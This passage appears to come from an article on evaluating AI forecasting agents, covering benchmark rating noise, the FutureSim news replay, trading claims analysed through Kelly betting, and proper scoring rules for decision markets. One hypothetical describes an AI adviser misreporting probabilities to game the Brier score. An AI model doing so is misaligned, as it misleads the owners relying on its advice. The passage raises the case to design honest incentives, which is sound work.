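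This method reduces the effect of late shocks but doesn't remove early luck. A player who starts on rich land has a better chance of winning from then on, and the rating counts that advantage as skill. AIVAT would subtract it. The researchers did, however, assign civilisations at random and adjust for their strengths. Without that adjustment, players moved by two or three places in the ranking.

The ratings can be unstable for dozens of games. Qwen-3.5 without summaries reached about 1550 early on, fell to about 1450 after 20 games and was near 1425 after 50 to 60. Kimi-K2.5 without summaries was volatile until about 40 games. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played only 28 games in each setup, which makes it hard to interpret the study's striking result that summaries lowered its rating by 99 points.

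The broad tiers seem reliable. Four entries scored between 1491 and 1503, about the same as the built-in AI's 1500, while a player that made its main choices at random scored 1339. The order within a tier is much less certain. Running the models cost about $10,500, which helps explain why there were not more games. Chen and colleagues suggest starting different models from the same saved game, which would remove the luck of the starting position, but they have not yet done this.

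### FutureSim

*FUTURESIM* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) replayed real news from January to March 2026, one day at a time, to test whether agents adapt to events. Agents searched the articles published so far, decided which of 330 questions to work on, and revised their forecasts. Their actions could not change the news, so every agent faced the same events.

GPT 5.5 did best, naming the right answer to about 25% of the questions, which is much better than it sounds because the questions gave no list of options. Several other agents had worse Brier-based scores than an agent that made no forecasts. The rankings stayed the same on the questions that every agent had answered. The software around a model also mattered. Models that had scored below zero rose above it when they were given tools for keeping notes and managing memory.

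Goel and colleagues ran each agent three times. With three runs, the 95% interval for an agent's average extends about 2.5 single-run standard deviations in each direction, compared with 0.7 for ten runs. GPT 5.5's large lead is therefore more convincing than any small gap between the agents below it.

More runs would average out the agents' randomness but not the effect of chance events, because every run covers the same three months. About half the questions concerned international politics or war, so one conflict may have determined the answers to several of them. The four best models all got the same 33 questions right and the same 229 wrong, so any differences in their accuracy come from only the other 68.

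Replay is better suited to comparing versions of one agent. GPT 5.5 got 24.8% right when it followed the news day by day and 17.9% when no new articles arrived. When the researchers asked it each question from scratch, one day before the question settled, it got 31.2%. When following the news day by day, it evidently failed to use some of the news it could have found. Bad luck is unlikely to explain the gap, because the questions and events were the same.

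### Simulated businesses and live trading

Other benchmarks let an agent's decisions affect how much money it has. Goel and colleagues compare several of them with FutureSim.

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Longest run, in actions | Reproducible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2 | Runs a simulated business | 6,000 | No |
| KellyBench | Bets on English football | 1,000 | Yes |
| PredictionArena | Trades on real prediction markets | Not reported | No |
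| FutureSim | Forecasts from replayed news | 4,000 | Yes |

In a simulated business, an early decision affects every later one, so thousands of actions produce only one final balance. An evaluator therefore needs many complete runs, with the same random demand for each agent where possible. Nobody can repeat a live market. Agents that trade in the same weeks face the same events, but their ranking is weak evidence about an agent that traded in another period. Anthropic's Project Vend, in which Claude ran a real shop, was more realistic still, but such trials are slow and expensive, and nobody can repeat them exactly with another model.

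Profits are also a very noisy measure of forecasting skill. Suppose an agent buys 50-cent tickets whose true chance of paying a dollar is 52.5%. Its expected profit is 5% of what it bets, but it needs about 1,600 independent bets of equal size before that profit is twice its standard error. If it buys 5-cent tickets with a 5.25% chance of paying a dollar, the expected profit is also 5%, but it needs about 32,000 bets. An evaluator should therefore record the agent's probabilities as well as its profits, and score them against the market price.

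### From $35 to $2 million

At a conference in June 2026, the founder of an AI forecasting company told Alexander that its system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Alexander believes the claim. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* attributes it to Preseen, whose AI came third in the spring Metaculus Cup. The post gives the gain as 100,000-fold, but going from $35 to $2 million is a gain of about 57,000-fold.

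Luck alone could turn $35 into $2 million, but only rarely. At fair prices, a trader's expected balance never changes, so no betting strategy has more than a 35 in 2,000,000 chance, or about 1 in 57,000, of reaching $2 million. If 5,700 traders had tried it by betting as boldly as possible, there would have been at most about a 10% chance that one succeeded. Nobody knows how many people started with a small account and an AI system, and those who lost their $35 had no reason to tell anyone. But selection is enough to explain the result only if a very large number of people tried.

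The size of the gain is a poor measure of skill because it depends so much on how much the trader bets each time. The table shows what $35 would become if a trader made 544 even-money bets, or two to three a day for seven months, and won 60% of them.

| Share of the account on each bet | Final balance |
|---|---|
| 1% | $101 |
| 10% | $125,000 |
| 20% | $2 million |
| 40% | $9 |

The forecasts are the same in every row. Betting 20%, the share given by the Kelly criterion, produces the fastest long-run growth, and betting twice that much loses money. Luck also has a large effect on the final balance. At 20% a bet, a trader with the same skill but luck one standard deviation worse would finish with about $19,000.

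The individual bets would be far better evidence. Winning 60% of 544 independent even-money bets is more than 4.6 standard deviations above the result expected by chance. To check the claim, an evaluator would need every trade and deposit from all the company's accounts, including any that failed. The trades would also show whether the profits came from forecasting or from something else, such as reacting to news faster than other traders. Preseen's result in the Metaculus Cup makes skill more plausible, but the account balance doesn't show how much skill it has.

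### Scoring advice about actions

An evaluator can also score the forecasts behind a plan. Suppose an AI adviser states the chance of success for each possible investment, and the port's owners choose the one that looks best. The owners can then score only the forecast for the investment they made.

The ordinary Brier score can reward bad advice in this situation. Suppose new cranes have an 80% chance of paying for themselves and a hotel has a 5% chance. If the adviser is honest, the owners buy the cranes, and the adviser's expected score is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If the adviser reports 1% for the cranes and 5% for the hotel, the owners build the hotel, and the expected score improves to 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. The lie about the cranes doesn't hurt the adviser's score, because nobody finds out whether they would have paid for themselves.

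Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, describe a remedy that Othman and Sandholm published in 2010. If the adviser gave the chosen action a probability q of success, the score is 2q − q² after a success and −q² after a failure, where higher is better. This equals one point for a success, or zero for a failure, minus the Brier score. An honest adviser whose probability is p has an expected score of p², which is 0.64 for the cranes and 0.0025 for the hotel, so the adviser now scores higher on average if the owners choose the cranes.

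The adviser still has no reason to be accurate about the hotel, and could report 30% without penalty. Othman and Sandholm proved that this problem is unavoidable if the owners always take the best-looking action. Chen and Kash worked out which scores are proper for any decision rule, including random ones.

The remedy fails in a decision market. In such a market, traders revise a shared set of forecasts, each is paid according to how much they improve the forecasts, and the final forecasts determine the decision. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, give the example of a manager choosing between two developers. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B 80%. A trader believes the right figures are 70% and 80%. If the trader reports this, the manager hires B, and the trader earns nothing because they left B's forecast unchanged.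 If the trader also pushes B below 70%, the manager hires A, the worse developer, and the trader can expect to profit from correcting A's forecast.

### Choosing at random

Chen, Kash and colleagues restore honest incentives by having the decision-maker sometimes choose at random. Every action a must have some chance dₐ of being taken, and the score for the action taken is s/dₐ, where s is an ordinary strictly proper score. The expected total is

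Σ dₐ × (expected s for a)/dₐ = Σ (expected s for a).

The chances cancel, so traders can't gain by influencing the decision. Each trader expects the same payoff as if someone tested every action, and does best by making every forecast honestly. If the choice is completely random, the forecasts also describe each action's effect, as with the earlier coin toss for cranes.

Choosing actions at random without the right weights can still reward inaccurate forecasts. In one of Chen and Kash's examples, the decision-maker picks each of two actions with a chance proportional to its forecast, and uses a score that is proper for a single adviser. The market's forecasts for the actions are 80% and 70%, which are correct, but the next trader does best by moving both to 75%. The decision-maker then can't tell from the forecasts which action is better.

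The main drawback is that the owners must sometimes do something they expect to fail. If they build the hotel 5% of the time, their overall chance of success falls from 80% to about 76%. When they do build it, once in 20 decisions, they must multiply the score by 20. Reducing the chance to 1% would lead to fewer bad decisions but raise the multiplier to 100. As the chance approaches zero, the most the owners could owe traders grows without limit. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) proposes an insurance scheme that passes this risk to a third party. But even with insurance, it would be unacceptable to choose a dangerous medical treatment at random.

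The method may be more practical for training AI systems in simulation, where a bad decision harms nobody. Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, used such scores to train simulated agents that each held part of the information needed for a decision.

Manipulation may also be rarer than the theory suggests. In online experiments, Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel found it only when a trader was alone, could move prices far enough, and knew that the decision would closely follow prices (*Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, 2017). Adding a second trader eliminated it. They conclude that always taking the best-looking action is better when manipulation is not a serious problem. However, owners who rely on a single AI adviser recreate the situation in which people did manipulate the market, and adding copies of the same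 model may not provide an independent second opinion.
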